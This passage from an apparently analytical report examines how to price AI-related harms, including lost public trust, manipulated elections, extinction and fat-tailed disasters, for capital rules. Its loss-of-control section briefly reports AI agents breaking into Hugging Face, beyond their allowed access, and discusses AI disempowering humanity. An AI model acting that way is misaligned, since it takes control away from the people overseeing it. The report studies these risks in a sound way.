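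The method's largest test came after the oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Most Americans would never visit that coast, but many cared about it. Alaska hired Richard Carson and colleagues to estimate what that concern was worth. Their survey asked people across the country whether they would pay a one-off tax for escort ships that would prevent another such spill. The median household would pay $31. Multiplied by about 91 million households, this came to $2.8 billion, which the researchers considered conservative. Exxon settled the governments' civil claims in 1991 for $900 million.

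Exxon also paid economists to examine the method, and their results were damaging. In the best-known study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save migratory birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. Different groups heard different numbers of birds:

| Birds saved | Average payment per household | Payment per thousand birds |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $40 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $3.90 |
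| 200,000 | $88 | $0.44 |

Respondents offered $80 per household in the smallest case and $88 in the largest, which involved a hundred times as many birds. An analyst who applied the price per bird from the smallest case to the largest would get $8,000 per household. A common explanation is that respondents were stating general support for a good cause.

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write rules for oil spill damages, asked a panel led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow for advice. In 1993, the panel concluded that surveys could give courts a reliable starting point for assessing damages, but only under strict conditions. These included:

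- Interview a random sample, preferably face to face.
- Ask what people would pay to prevent a future harm, not what compensation they would want.
- Phrase the question as a vote on a specific programme at a specific cost.
- Describe the harm and the programme accurately, and check that people understood them.
- Remind people of their budget and of similar things they could still enjoy.
- Show that answers respond adequately to the size of the harm.

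Defenders of the method can fairly reply that respondents in the bird survey were also told the deaths were "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the population, so they could reasonably have judged all three harms small. Carson later reviewed many other surveys and found that in most of them the answers did vary with the size of the harm. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, Richard Bishop and colleagues met the panel's test with a survey in which households would pay $136 to prevent one set of injuries and $153 to prevent a larger set. The increase is in the right direction, but there is no way to check whether 13% more is the right amount.

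Damage to public knowledge would fail some of these conditions even with a perfect questionnaire. The Alaska survey could show people photographs of the coast and describe the escort ships, but a survey on trust would have to describe a gradual change that researchers can't yet measure and a programme that nobody knows how to run. A government would have to run the programme, and people who distrust the government would vote against funding it, so the measured value of trust would fall as trust fell.

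Manipulation makes the answers still harder to interpret. Unlike a family that has lost a relative, a voter persuaded by false claims usually doesn't know that anything is wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people's sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The people most harmed might therefore offer to pay the least to prevent the harm.

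### The Swiss price list

Switzerland's government already puts money values on lost trust. BABS's *Methode zur nationalen Risikoanalyse* (2026), from the Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection, sets out how experts estimate the damage from disasters using twelve indicators, including deaths, damaged ecosystems and loss of trust in the state and its institutions. Each indicator has a price in Swiss francs (CHF), so that planners can add them up. A death costs CHF 7.4 million, based on a value of a statistical life. For loss of trust, experts choose one of eight verbal classes, each with its own price:

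| Class | Loss of trust in the state and its institutions | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few days, on matters of medium importance, with very critical press | CHF 27 million |
| 2 | One to a few weeks, on matters of medium importance, with isolated demonstrations | CHF 87 million |
| 3 | One to a few weeks, on important matters | CHF 270 million |
| 4 | A few to several weeks, with fake news and larger demonstrations | CHF 870 million |
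| 5 | Several weeks, with some mass demonstrations and even strikes | CHF 2.7 billion |
| 6 | Several weeks, affecting trust in general, with mass demonstrations nationwide | CHF 8.7 billion |
| 7 | Up to several months, with more fake news and general strikes | CHF 27 billion |
| 8 | Lasting or irreversible, with local groups running public life themselves, even vigilantes | CHF 87 billion |

The method shows that officials can do this and use the results. BABS's *Katastrophen und Notlagen Schweiz 2025* applies it to 44 hazards, using estimates from about 265 experts, to help set priorities for disaster planning.

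BABS takes its prices for lost trust from a different indicator, damage to property and the cost of the response, which also has eight classes. It prices class 6 of lost trust at CHF 8.7 billion because that is the middle value of class 6 of property damage. The price therefore depends on the decision to put several weeks of nationwide mass demonstrations in class 6, not on any measurement of trust.

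Each step up the list multiplies the value by about 3.2, so if two experts choose classes two steps apart, their values differ by a factor of about ten. The list also stops at CHF 87 billion, roughly a tenth of Switzerland's annual output, however long the breakdown lasts. The descriptions rely on visible unrest such as demonstrations, so they suit a sudden crisis but would not capture the harm if AI made people slowly give up on politics and stay at home.

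The Swiss method also can't produce a loss distribution for a deliberate attack on public trust. Experts estimate how often natural and technical disasters happen, but BABS considers such estimates unreliable for deliberate acts, because attackers are unpredictable and cases are few. Its experts instead rate how plausible the act is on a scale from 1 to 5, and BABS shows the results on a separate chart because plausibility and frequency aren't comparable. An AI-driven campaign to discredit an election would get a damage estimate in francs and a plausibility rating of, say, 3.5, which isn't enough to calculate a value-at-risk (VaR).

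Even for accidents, the method prices only one severe scenario per hazard rather than a range of outcomes. The agency says that a total over the full range could differ from its results, and that the prices reflect social preferences and can strongly affect the totals. In KATARISK, an earlier Swiss analysis, BABS gave larger events more weight by multiplying the monetary value by 1 for the smallest class of event and by 100 for the largest. The current method leaves any such adjustment to the people who interpret the results.

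### The argument that no exact price exists

The problems so far could be practical, and better surveys might fix them. But some philosophers think that goods such as friendship or political freedom have no exact price. They call two values incommensurable when no common unit can measure both.

The argument most relevant to a loss distribution starts from what a price has to do:

1. To enter a harm in a money distribution, there must be an amount of money whose loss is exactly as bad as the harm.
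2. If two losses are exactly as bad as each other, making one of them slightly smaller makes the other one worse.
3. For some pairs of losses, neither is worse than the other, and making one slightly smaller doesn't change that.
4. So for those pairs, no exactly equal amount of money exists.

The third claim is central to Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). A country might have to accept either a $50 billion recession or ten years without independent courts, and many well-informed people would say that neither is clearly worse. If the two were exactly equally bad, reducing the recession to $49.9 billion would settle the choice, but that doesn't seem to make the choice any clearer.

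Nobody has said what fact would make $63.2 billion the correct price for losing the courts and $63.1 billion wrong. Until someone does, Raz's explanation seems at least as good as the objection that a correct price exists and people are unsure what it is. If the objection is right, an analyst could use a range for the price, as SaferAI's experts did for cybercrime. Introspection can't refute the objection, since being unsure of the price may feel the same as there being no correct price.

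Ruth Chang argues in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Practical Reason* (1997) that two things can be compared even if they have no common unit. Permanent loss of free elections is plainly worse than losing $100, even if no sum equals it. She later argued that two things can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equal. On her view, the $50 billion recession and the lost courts could be on a par, while a $50 million loss would be clearly less bad than losing the courts. A regulator could then defend a lower and an upper bound, but no single figure between them.

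A separate argument, made by Raz, is that refusing to trade some things for money is part of valuing them properly, so someone who would sell a friendship doesn't fully have one. Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value different things in different ways, and that willingness to pay captures only how they value things as consumers. A citizen might be willing to sell a vote for $50, but buying votes is illegal, and few people would value an election at $50 times the number of voters. People surveyed about what they would pay to protect democracy have to answer as consumers, though they may want to answer as citizens.

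Cass Sunstein argues in *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law* (1994) that forcing different kinds of goods onto one scale distorts how people reasonably think about them. He favours showing officials each effect separately before they choose, and doesn't conclude that they should avoid hard choices.

### What a budget proves

Economists can reply that governments already trade these goods for money every year, because they spend a limited amount on protecting elections and the rest on other things. Each of these spending decisions implies a rate of exchange, even if no one states it.

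Suppose a parliament pays $50 million for a security programme that cuts the chance of a manipulated election from 2% to 1%. It then rejects a second programme that would remove the remaining 1% for $200 million. It has acted as though preventing one manipulated election were worth at least $5 billion and less than $20 billion:

$50 million / 0.01 = $5 billion

$200 million / 0.01 = $20 billion

This shows that refusing to set a price doesn't avoid the trade-off, and that a regulator who leaves epistemic damage out of a capital rule has valued it at zero for that purpose, just as the EPA's dollar totals left out emissions it had stopped pricing. That is a serious objection to treating incommensurability as a reason to leave the harm out.

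It doesn't show that there is one correct rate. The parliament's choices fit every figure between $5 billion and $20 billion, as one would expect on Chang's view, and another budget might imply a range that doesn't overlap with this one. Implied rates can differ widely even for the same good. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (1995), Tammy Tengs and colleagues found that American measures cost a median of $42,000 per year of life saved, while some saved money overall and others cost more than $10 billion per year of life. These differences came from separate decisions by separate bodies, and no legislature held both views of what a year of life is worth.

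An implied exchange rate may also be one that nobody would accept. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate AI risks, and the experts rated false information among the five most severe. The top severity class covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale harm to things such as democratic norms. Treating the first two thresholds as equivalent values a death at $100,000, which is 1/130 of the $13 million in the epidemic example. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. The Swiss price list similarly implies that an irreversible loss of public trust is as bad as about 11,800 deaths, though BABS never asked anyone to compare the two.

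Budget decisions also involve small changes in risk, so the values they imply are marginal. Paying $50 million to cut a risk by one percentage point is little evidence of what a country would give up to keep holding elections.

So a regulator could adopt a rate for epistemic damage by decision, as Switzerland has, and apply the same rate to every developer. This would give consistent rankings and stop the harm from counting as zero. Suppose that each year there is a 0.5% chance of a manipulated election and no other loss. The 99% expected shortfall (ES) is then half the value assigned to the election, or $2.5 billion to $10 billion on the parliament's range. Evidence could correct the probability, but the price would be a political choice. Since a manipulated election could change who makes that choice, a legislature would be wise to set the price beforehand and make it hard to lower.

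## Loss of control and human extinction

A legislature that sets a price for a manipulated election can expect elections, courts and money to exist afterwards, but loss of control over AI could end all three. Economists have still tried to put money figures on it, including Charles Jones of Stanford in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). Their models calculate how much people should spend to make a catastrophe slightly less likely, whereas a loss distribution requires the size of the loss if the catastrophe happens.

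### Incident, disempowerment, extinction

In a contained incident, people lose control of a system for a while and then regain it, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The costs of these incidents are already in money, so the incidents matter more as evidence of how often control fails. If one in 10,000 such incidents grew into a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe from the 80 or so that California says OpenAI admitted would have been about 0.8%. Nobody knows whether the real ratio is one in a hundred or one in a billion.

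Permanent disempowerment leaves people alive but unable to correct the AI systems or decide their own future. A loss estimate based on the value of a statistical life (VSL) would be zero because nobody dies, and economic output might even grow. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, liken the survivors to zoo animals and count the outcome as doom alongside extinction. Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (slides dated 2023, presumably by mistake), adds mass unemployment from automation and extreme concentration of power as possible catastrophes without mass death.

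An analyst could borrow a method from health economics, where researchers rate a year with an illness as a fraction of a healthy year. If people judged a disempowered life to be 30% worse than a free one, eight billion lives at $13 million each would give a loss of about $31 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion):

0.3 × $13 million × 8 billion = $31.2 quadrillion

The 30% figure is invented, and there is no past experience to estimate it from. Even its sign is debatable. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes earlier models for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence would cause harm, and examines what incentives it would have to help or harm people.

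In the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the minister and economist Andrew Leigh writes the value of the future as the sum of people's wellbeing over time, multiplied by a survival term that is 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. A depression or a war lowers consumption for some years, but extinction sets the survival term to zero permanently, so the loss is all the wellbeing that would have followed.

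### Published probabilities

Growiec and Prettner split the probability of doom into four steps. AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task arrives (p1). It takes over the important decisions (p2). Its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (p3), or they begin well but go wrong later and nobody can correct them (p4):

p(doom) = p1 × p2 × (p3 + (1 − p3) × p4)

With invented values of 50% for p1 and p2 and 20% for p3 and p4, the formula gives 9%. Raising p3 and p4 to 50% gives 19%. The formula leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse by people.

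The collected estimates range from 0% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, who write about AI risk). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, estimates about 50%. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given figures of about 10% to 25%. In February 2025 the forecasting site Metaculus put human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 9%, with about 8 percentage points of that from AI. Metaculus forecasters have little reason to predict extinction, since their scores won't matter if it happens.

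Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Leigh reports that the median probability of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Between 41% and 51% of respondents put it above 10%. Lashkari lists several biases that may affect such answers, including question framing and overconfidence, and quotes critics who think the survey assumes the outlook of people already worried about doom.

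These numbers cover different periods. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, convert a century's risk into a decade's by assuming that every decade is equally dangerous. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10% over a century then becomes about 1% per decade:

1 − (1 − 0.10)^(1/10) = 1.05%

By the same method, the Metaculus figure gives a risk of about 1.1% for this decade, and philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10% before 2070 gives at least 2.1%. The true risk could be lower if the most dangerous systems are further off, or much higher if they are close.

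Most of the estimates also combine extinction with disempowerment. Someone who multiplies a 5% estimate by the value of everyone's life therefore assumes that everyone dies in every outcome the estimate covers.

### From the value of a life to a share of GDP

Jones starts by valuing a life at $10 million, which implies that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. That is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000. If the danger lies 10 to 20 years ahead, the payment comes to 5% to 10% of income a year. He then reduces the figure because spending may not remove the whole risk.

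His model has a typical person choose between consumption now and safety:

maximise u(c) + (1 − r(x)) × βV, where c + x = y

A person divides income y between consumption c and safety spending x. The function u(c) gives the wellbeing from consumption, r(x) is the probability that everybody dies at the end of the period, V is the wellbeing the person expects from the rest of their life, and β discounts V because it comes later. The person should keep spending on safety until the next dollar would add as much wellbeing through safety as through consumption.

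Safety spending brings diminishing returns. If G is the number of years' worth of GDP spent in total, the remaining risk is:

r = r0 × ((1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^G)

Jones sets the starting risk r0 at 1% for the coming decade. He assumes that money can remove half of it (φ = 0.5), and that one year's whole GDP would remove half of that removable part (ξ = 0.5). The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, 1.58 years' worth in all, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He changes one assumption at a time:

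| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% |
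| Danger comes in 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

More effective safety spending can lower the optimal total from 15.8% of GDP to 12.5%, because less of it is needed. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, including a starting risk from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs, it was zero because the risk was tiny or money could do little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

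Jones supports these figures by comparing AI risk with the coronavirus pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He concedes that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. Lashkari replies that the pandemic's deaths and costs were concrete in a way that AI risk is not. He suggests climate change as a parallel, on which the United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP.

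### A problem with the units

The baseline result doesn't fit Jones's initial calculation. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 a year for ten years costs each person about $134,000. It cuts their risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life, so people would be paying about four times what the safety is worth to them.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model measures spending in units of ten years' GDP, as a footnote confirms, but values a remaining life at 180 units, which is correct only if a unit is one year's consumption. The model therefore weights survival ten times too heavily relative to spending. With matching units, the same equations give optimal spending of zero at the 1% baseline, and spending becomes worthwhile only when the decade's risk exceeds about 2.4%. Optimal spending in most of the table's other rows also falls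 to zero or close to it. Counting one future generation would still justify spending about 3% of GDP a year.

The correction makes the answer depend even more on the assumed probability. The next table solves the model for the published range, with Jones's baseline for everything else:

| Risk in the coming decade | Estimates of about this size | Best yearly spending, original units | Best yearly spending, matching units |
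|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | Ord and Metaculus, spread evenly over time | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | Carlsmith, spread evenly | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | The survey's lower median, if it all falls in this decade | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | The survey's higher median, on the same condition | 39.5% | 15.8% |
| 25% | The top of the laboratory heads' range, on the same condition | 48.2% | 25.5% |
| 50% | Hinton, on the same condition | 54.5% | 32.6% |

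If experts use the same units and differ only on whether the risk this decade is 1% or 5%, they disagree on whether to spend nothing or 8% of GDP.

This doesn't show that safety spending is a waste. The baseline assumes that spending a whole year's GDP removes only a quarter of the total risk, and that even the first dollars are no more effective than this implies. The first few billion dollars would probably reduce risk more effectively, since hardly anyone has tried the obvious measures. Jones's separate estimate assumes only that raising safety spending by 1% lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. In matching units, that justifies spending about 0.18% of GDP a year for a decade, or some $56 billion a year in the United States. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, "straightforward to justify". That is much closer to 0.18% than his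 8% average is.

### Counting only people alive today

Shulman and Thornley ask whether a particular list of measures to reduce the risks from pandemics, nuclear war and AI passes the cost-benefit test that American agencies already use. They don't look for the best level of spending. The measures include vaccine research, monitoring waterways for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research, and together would cost less than $400 billion over ten years.

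They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and assume that the measures cut its probability this decade by 0.1 percentage points. With a world population below nine billion, each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 of 330 million American lives on average. They then choose the assumptions least favourable to their case, with the lowest VSL that the Department of Transportation uses, the highest official discount rate, and all the benefits arriving at the end of the decade:

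181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion / 1.07^10 = $646 billion

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so $517 billion of the benefit remains even if future generations are given no weight. They think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that cut, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefit rises to about $8 trillion.

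The result depends on the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk. They defend this figure by asking the reader to imagine many worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That is plausible but not measured. Under Jones's baseline curve, $400 billion would have cut the risk by less than 0.005 points, and the measures would have failed the test by a wide margin. So whether the spending is worthwhile depends at least as much on how far it reduces the risk as on the dollar value assigned to a life.

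AI accounts for only about $10 billion of the $400 billion. To break even, that $10 billion would have to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. This is a modest threshold, and the argument is probably the strongest form of the economic case, because every step uses a small risk and a price that agencies have applied for decades.

### Extinction against fast growth

Growiec and Prettner ask whether a planner who cares about everybody would build transformative AI at all. Without it, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With it, consumption might grow by 5% to 40% a year, but everyone might die. The planner compares total wellbeing in each case.

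The extinction risk the planner accepts depends almost entirely on θ, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner accepts a risk of immediate extinction of up to 45% if θ = 1, but only about 1 in 100,000 if θ = 2. Growiec and Prettner consider θ = 2 realistic and conclude that humanity should nearly always avoid taking the risk.

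The 1 in 100,000 figure depends heavily on the subsistence level, the consumption at which the model sets wellbeing to zero. The published figures are consistent with a starting consumption of about 47,000 times that level, as if a person could live on a dollar a year. With θ = 2, a person starting there already has 99.998% of the wellbeing that any amount of money could bring, so growth adds almost nothing to offset the risk. These numbers also imply that a year of life is worth more than $2 billion, whereas Lashkari uses about $250,000.

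Jones's slides report similar but less extreme limits from a 2024 paper. For 10% growth, people would accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 33% if θ = 1, but at most 2% if θ is 2 or 3. If AI also halved the death rate by curing diseases, they would accept a risk of about 25% even with θ = 3, because they would eventually die of other causes anyway.

With θ = 1, Growiec and Prettner's planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The planner's economy grows 30% a year, so after seven years the remaining eighth would equal all of today's consumption. Most of the willingness to pay therefore comes from future consumption, which a regulator couldn't collect now.

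### Why the price of a small cut doesn't give the size of the loss

All these models use the rate at which people trade money for small changes in risk. Jones needs to know how much one more dollar of safety spending reduces risk, and Shulman and Thornley price a change of 0.055 percentage points. VaR and expected shortfall (ES) instead require the loss in a year when the catastrophe happens, when its probability is 100%.

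The usual objection to the VSL, that it applies only to small personal risks, is weak when the VSL is used for a spending estimate. At a 1% risk, the hypothetical person in the section on deaths from AI misuse would pay only about 5% less than the VSL implies. The objection is stronger for someone who believes the 25% or 50% estimates, and it rules out multiplying the VSL by eight billion certain deaths.

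What would people accept as compensation for certain death? In Jones's model, with θ = 2, extra consumption loses value so fast that even unlimited consumption for the coming decade would add only as much wellbeing as ten years' income would if every extra dollar counted as much as the next one does today. The rest of the person's life is worth about 120 years' income on the same scale. So no payment during the decade, however large, could compensate them for a risk of death above about 8%:

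10 / 120 ≈ 8%

In this model, a loss based on compensation stops having a finite value at a probability of death well below 100%. This doesn't undermine the spending estimates, which use what people would pay.

An analyst can get a finite number by choosing a method. The table assumes that extinction has a 0.1% annual probability and that no other losses occur, so the 99% expected shortfall (ES) is a tenth of the loss from extinction. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year.

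| How the loss is measured | Size of the loss | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|
| The most people would pay, if all had the $1.3 million of the invented person | $10 quadrillion | $1 quadrillion |
| VSL at average world income, about $2 million | $16 quadrillion | $1.6 quadrillion |
| VSL at American incomes, $13 million | $104 quadrillion | $10 quadrillion |
| The same, plus one future generation weighted as Jones does | $312 quadrillion | $31 quadrillion |
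| The same, plus 100 future generations | $21 quintillion | $2.1 quintillion |
| The least people would accept | no finite sum | no finite sum |

A quintillion is a thousand quadrillion. The smallest expected shortfall is about nine times what the world produces in a year. No company could hold that much capital, so a capital rule based on any of these numbers would effectively ban any developer with a measurable share of the risk.

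VaR gives no more guidance, because it jumps at a cut-off, as it did for the epidemic forecasts. At the 99.9% level, the cut-off is an annual probability of 0.1%, so revising the decade's risk from 1% (0.1005% a year) to 0.99% (0.0994% a year) would cut VaR from $104 quadrillion to zero.

### Future generations

Whether the loss includes people who don't yet exist is an ethical question. The philosopher Derek Parfit contrasted a total view, which adds up all wellbeing, with person-affecting views, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. If only existing people matter, the loss from extinction is eight billion deaths. On the total view, the loss also includes every worthwhile life that would have followed. Leigh cites an estimate that there could be a billion billion future people for each person who has ever lived.

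Jones counts one future generation the size of today's population and values a newborn's life at twice that of the average living person, because the average person is already about 40. This triples the value of survival. He describes the assumption as modest, and it is, but no observation could show that counting one generation is right and counting 100 is wrong.

Economists normally keep such sums finite by discounting. But at a discount rate of 5% a year, one life today is worth more than eight billion lives 500 years from now. Leigh points out that by this arithmetic, Christopher Columbus would be worth more than everyone alive today. Growiec and Prettner note that without discounting, a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value.

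*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) gives a reason to discount the future that doesn't depend on valuing later people less. Parents can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but nobody can hedge against human extinction, so the risk of extinction always belongs in the discount rate. As a result, people who take that risk seriously become more impatient and less willing to pay to reduce it.

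This has an odd effect on a risk measure. Suppose that extinction has the same probability m every year, that nothing else discounts the future, and that a year of everyone's life is worth v. Humanity can then expect to last 1/m more years, so extinction costs v/m. For any m below 1%, the 99% ES is:

(m / 0.01) × (v / m) = 100 × v

The yearly probability of extinction cancels out of the expected shortfall (ES). Cutting it from 0.1% to 0.01% would make the expected future ten times as long and leave the ES unchanged, so a supervisor who relied on the ES could not reward anyone for making AI safer. This result depends on the risk being permanent. If the danger ends once people solve the control problem, reducing it would lower the ES.

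Shulman and Thornley would leave future generations out of government cost-benefit analysis, even though they think people should argue for those generations' importance. A government that treated their non-existence as an overwhelming loss would have to accept extreme costs for tiny cuts in risk. It might build self-sufficient underground colonies or pay researchers large salaries to work on something else, and voters would remove it from office. This is a good political argument for counting only people alive now. But the loss is then finite because of a choice about whom to count, and data could not show that a different choice is wrong.

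### Money after the economy has ended

Money is a claim on goods and services that other people provide. After extinction there would be nothing to buy and nobody to compensate, so financial reserves could not offset any of the loss. Disempowerment might leave shops and bank accounts in place, but people could not buy back control.

Defenders of the economic models can fairly answer that living people state the price before the event, in a working economy, and that it expresses what they would give up to make the event less likely. Jones converts wellbeing into dollars using the value of an additional dollar to someone with today's typical income, so he doesn't need to know what a dollar would be worth in a world without people.

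The answer works for budgets and also for charges. Jones raises the possibility of a tax on the chips used for AI that would fund safety research. A government could also bill each developer for the risk it adds. A system that raised everyone's yearly chance of death through extinction by one in a million would cost each person $13 at the American VSL, an ordinary trade between money and safety. Over eight billion people, the developer would owe:

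0.000001 × 8 billion × $13 million = $104 billion a year

In a combined total, an error of one in a million in the estimated probability of extinction would outweigh the $67.9 billion a year that Anterola and colleagues calculated for the cybercrime a publicly available model would add. Published estimates of the extinction risk differ by tens of percentage points.

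## Fat-tailed losses and the dismal theorem

Extinction is a single outcome, so an analyst can assign it one size and one probability. Epidemics, wars and computer worms come in many sizes, and their average size depends on how quickly the large ones become rare. In a fat-tailed distribution, large events become rare so slowly that extreme losses dominate the average. Sometimes the average is infinite, which makes the expected shortfall (ES) infinite too.

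### The tail index

The standard fat-tailed distribution is the Pareto distribution, which has a smallest loss L and a tail index α:

P(loss > x) = (L / x)^α

The tail index α determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. If α is 2, losses above $10 million are a hundred times as rare as losses above $1 million. If α is 1, they are ten times as rare, and if α is 0.8, about six times.

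When α is above 1, the average loss is αL / (α − 1). At 1 or below, the average is infinite. If α is 1, losses between $10 million and $100 million are a tenth as likely as losses between $1 million and $10 million but ten times as large, so both ranges add the same amount to the average. Each further tenfold range adds that amount again, so the total grows without limit.

With p for the confidence level, value-at-risk (VaR) and ES are:

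VaR(p) = L × (1 − p)^(−1/α)

ES(p) = VaR(p) × α / (α − 1), if α is above 1

For a smallest loss of $1 million, the formulas give:

| Tail index | Average loss | 99% VaR | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.5 million | $4.6 million | $7 million |
| 2 | $2 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| 1.5 | $3 million | $22 million | $65 million |
| 1.1 | $11 million | $66 million | $724 million |
| 1 | infinite | $100 million | infinite |
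| 0.8 | infinite | $316 million | infinite |

VaR stays finite at every index, but it penalises pooling when the average loss is infinite. If two independent risks have the same index, their total exceeds a large x almost always because one of them does so alone, which has a probability of about 2 × (L / x)^α. The VaR of the pair is therefore about 2^(1/α) times the VaR of one risk, compared with 2 times for two separate firms. For an index of 2 the pair's multiple is 1.4, so two firms that merge need less capital than they did separately. For an index of 0.8 it is 2.4, so the merged firm needs more.

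The effect grows with the number of risks. Friedman's shared liability scheme would pool liability for catastrophes across all frontier developers. If five developers had independent risks with a tail index of 0.8 and the pool had to cover the harm in full, the pool's VaR would be about 7.5 times that of one developer. A supervisor who used VaR would conclude that sharing the liability had made the industry riskier, although the harm to the public was the same.

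### What a cap does to the average

Suppose a kind of disaster happens once a year, kills at least 1,000 people and has a tail index of 0.8. In half of all years it kills fewer than 2,400 people, but the average death toll is infinite.

No disaster can kill more than the 8 billion or so people alive, so an analyst can rule out every death toll above a cap H and scale up the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. The average is then finite:

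average = L × α / (1 − α) × ((H / L)^(1 − α) − 1) / (1 − (L / H)^α)

The last factor is almost exactly 1 here. With a cap of 8 billion, the average is 4 × 1,000 × (24.02 − 1), or about 92,000 deaths a year. With a cap of 8 million, it is 4 × 1,000 × (6.03 − 1), or about 20,000. (An analyst who counted every larger disaster as one that kills exactly H people would get 116,000 and 26,000.)

| Largest possible death toll | Average | 99% VaR | 99% ES |
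|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 20,000 | 289,000 | 1.2 million |
| 150 million | 39,000 | 313,000 | 3.1 million |
| 8 billion | 92,000 | 316,000 | 8.3 million |
| No limit | infinite | 316,000 | infinite |

The VaR barely depends on the cap, while the ES rises sevenfold between the first row and the third. At $13 million per death, the ES rises from about $15 trillion to $108 trillion, which is roughly the world's annual output.

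More than a third of the average of 92,000 comes from years in which over a billion people die. Such years have a probability of about 1 in 78,000, which is far too small to check against historical records. If the true probability were half or double that, the average would change noticeably.

### Epidemics and wars

One reason to expect a tail index below 1 is that infections multiply, and multiplication can turn ordinary uncertainty into a fat tail. Suppose an outbreak has killed 1,000 people, and each time the death toll doubles, it has the same chance of doubling again before the outbreak ends. If that chance is one half, a toll twice as large is half as likely, so the index is 1. If the chance is 57%, the index is about 0.8.

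If the toll can double at most 22 times, it can reach about 4.2 billion. The average toll is about 5,100 if each further doubling has a 45% chance, and about 40,000 if it has a 55% chance. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) describes another form of the same paradox, in which an epidemic's growth rate is thin-tailed but its death toll is not. For AI misuse, this means that a modest change in how well people contain outbreaks could matter more than a large change in how many start.

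The historical record roughly fits this picture. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The median toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. If the underlying average were finite, the largest epidemic's share of all deaths would shrink as the record grew, but the data showed no sign of this.

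World population rules out a truly infinite average, so Cirillo and Taleb transformed the data. With L for the smallest toll and H for the world's population, they replaced each toll Y by:

Z = L − H × ln((H − Y) / (H − L))

For any epidemic on record, the transformed toll Z is almost the same as the actual toll Y. For example, a toll of 150 million becomes about 151 million. But as Y approaches the whole population, Z grows without limit, so standard methods for unbounded fat tails apply to it. Z had an estimated tail index of about 0.62 for the 25 or so epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths. After conversion back to actual deaths, the estimated average for those epidemics was 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million in the record. The average for all epidemics rose from 4.9 million to 7 million.

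The estimate of the index is imprecise. Its reciprocal is reported as 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. Two standard errors on either side allow an index from about 0.4 to 1.7, so the data don't exclude a finite average. When every death toll was varied at random by up to 20%, the best estimate still implied an infinite average. That test addresses errors in the historical sources but not the small number of large epidemics.

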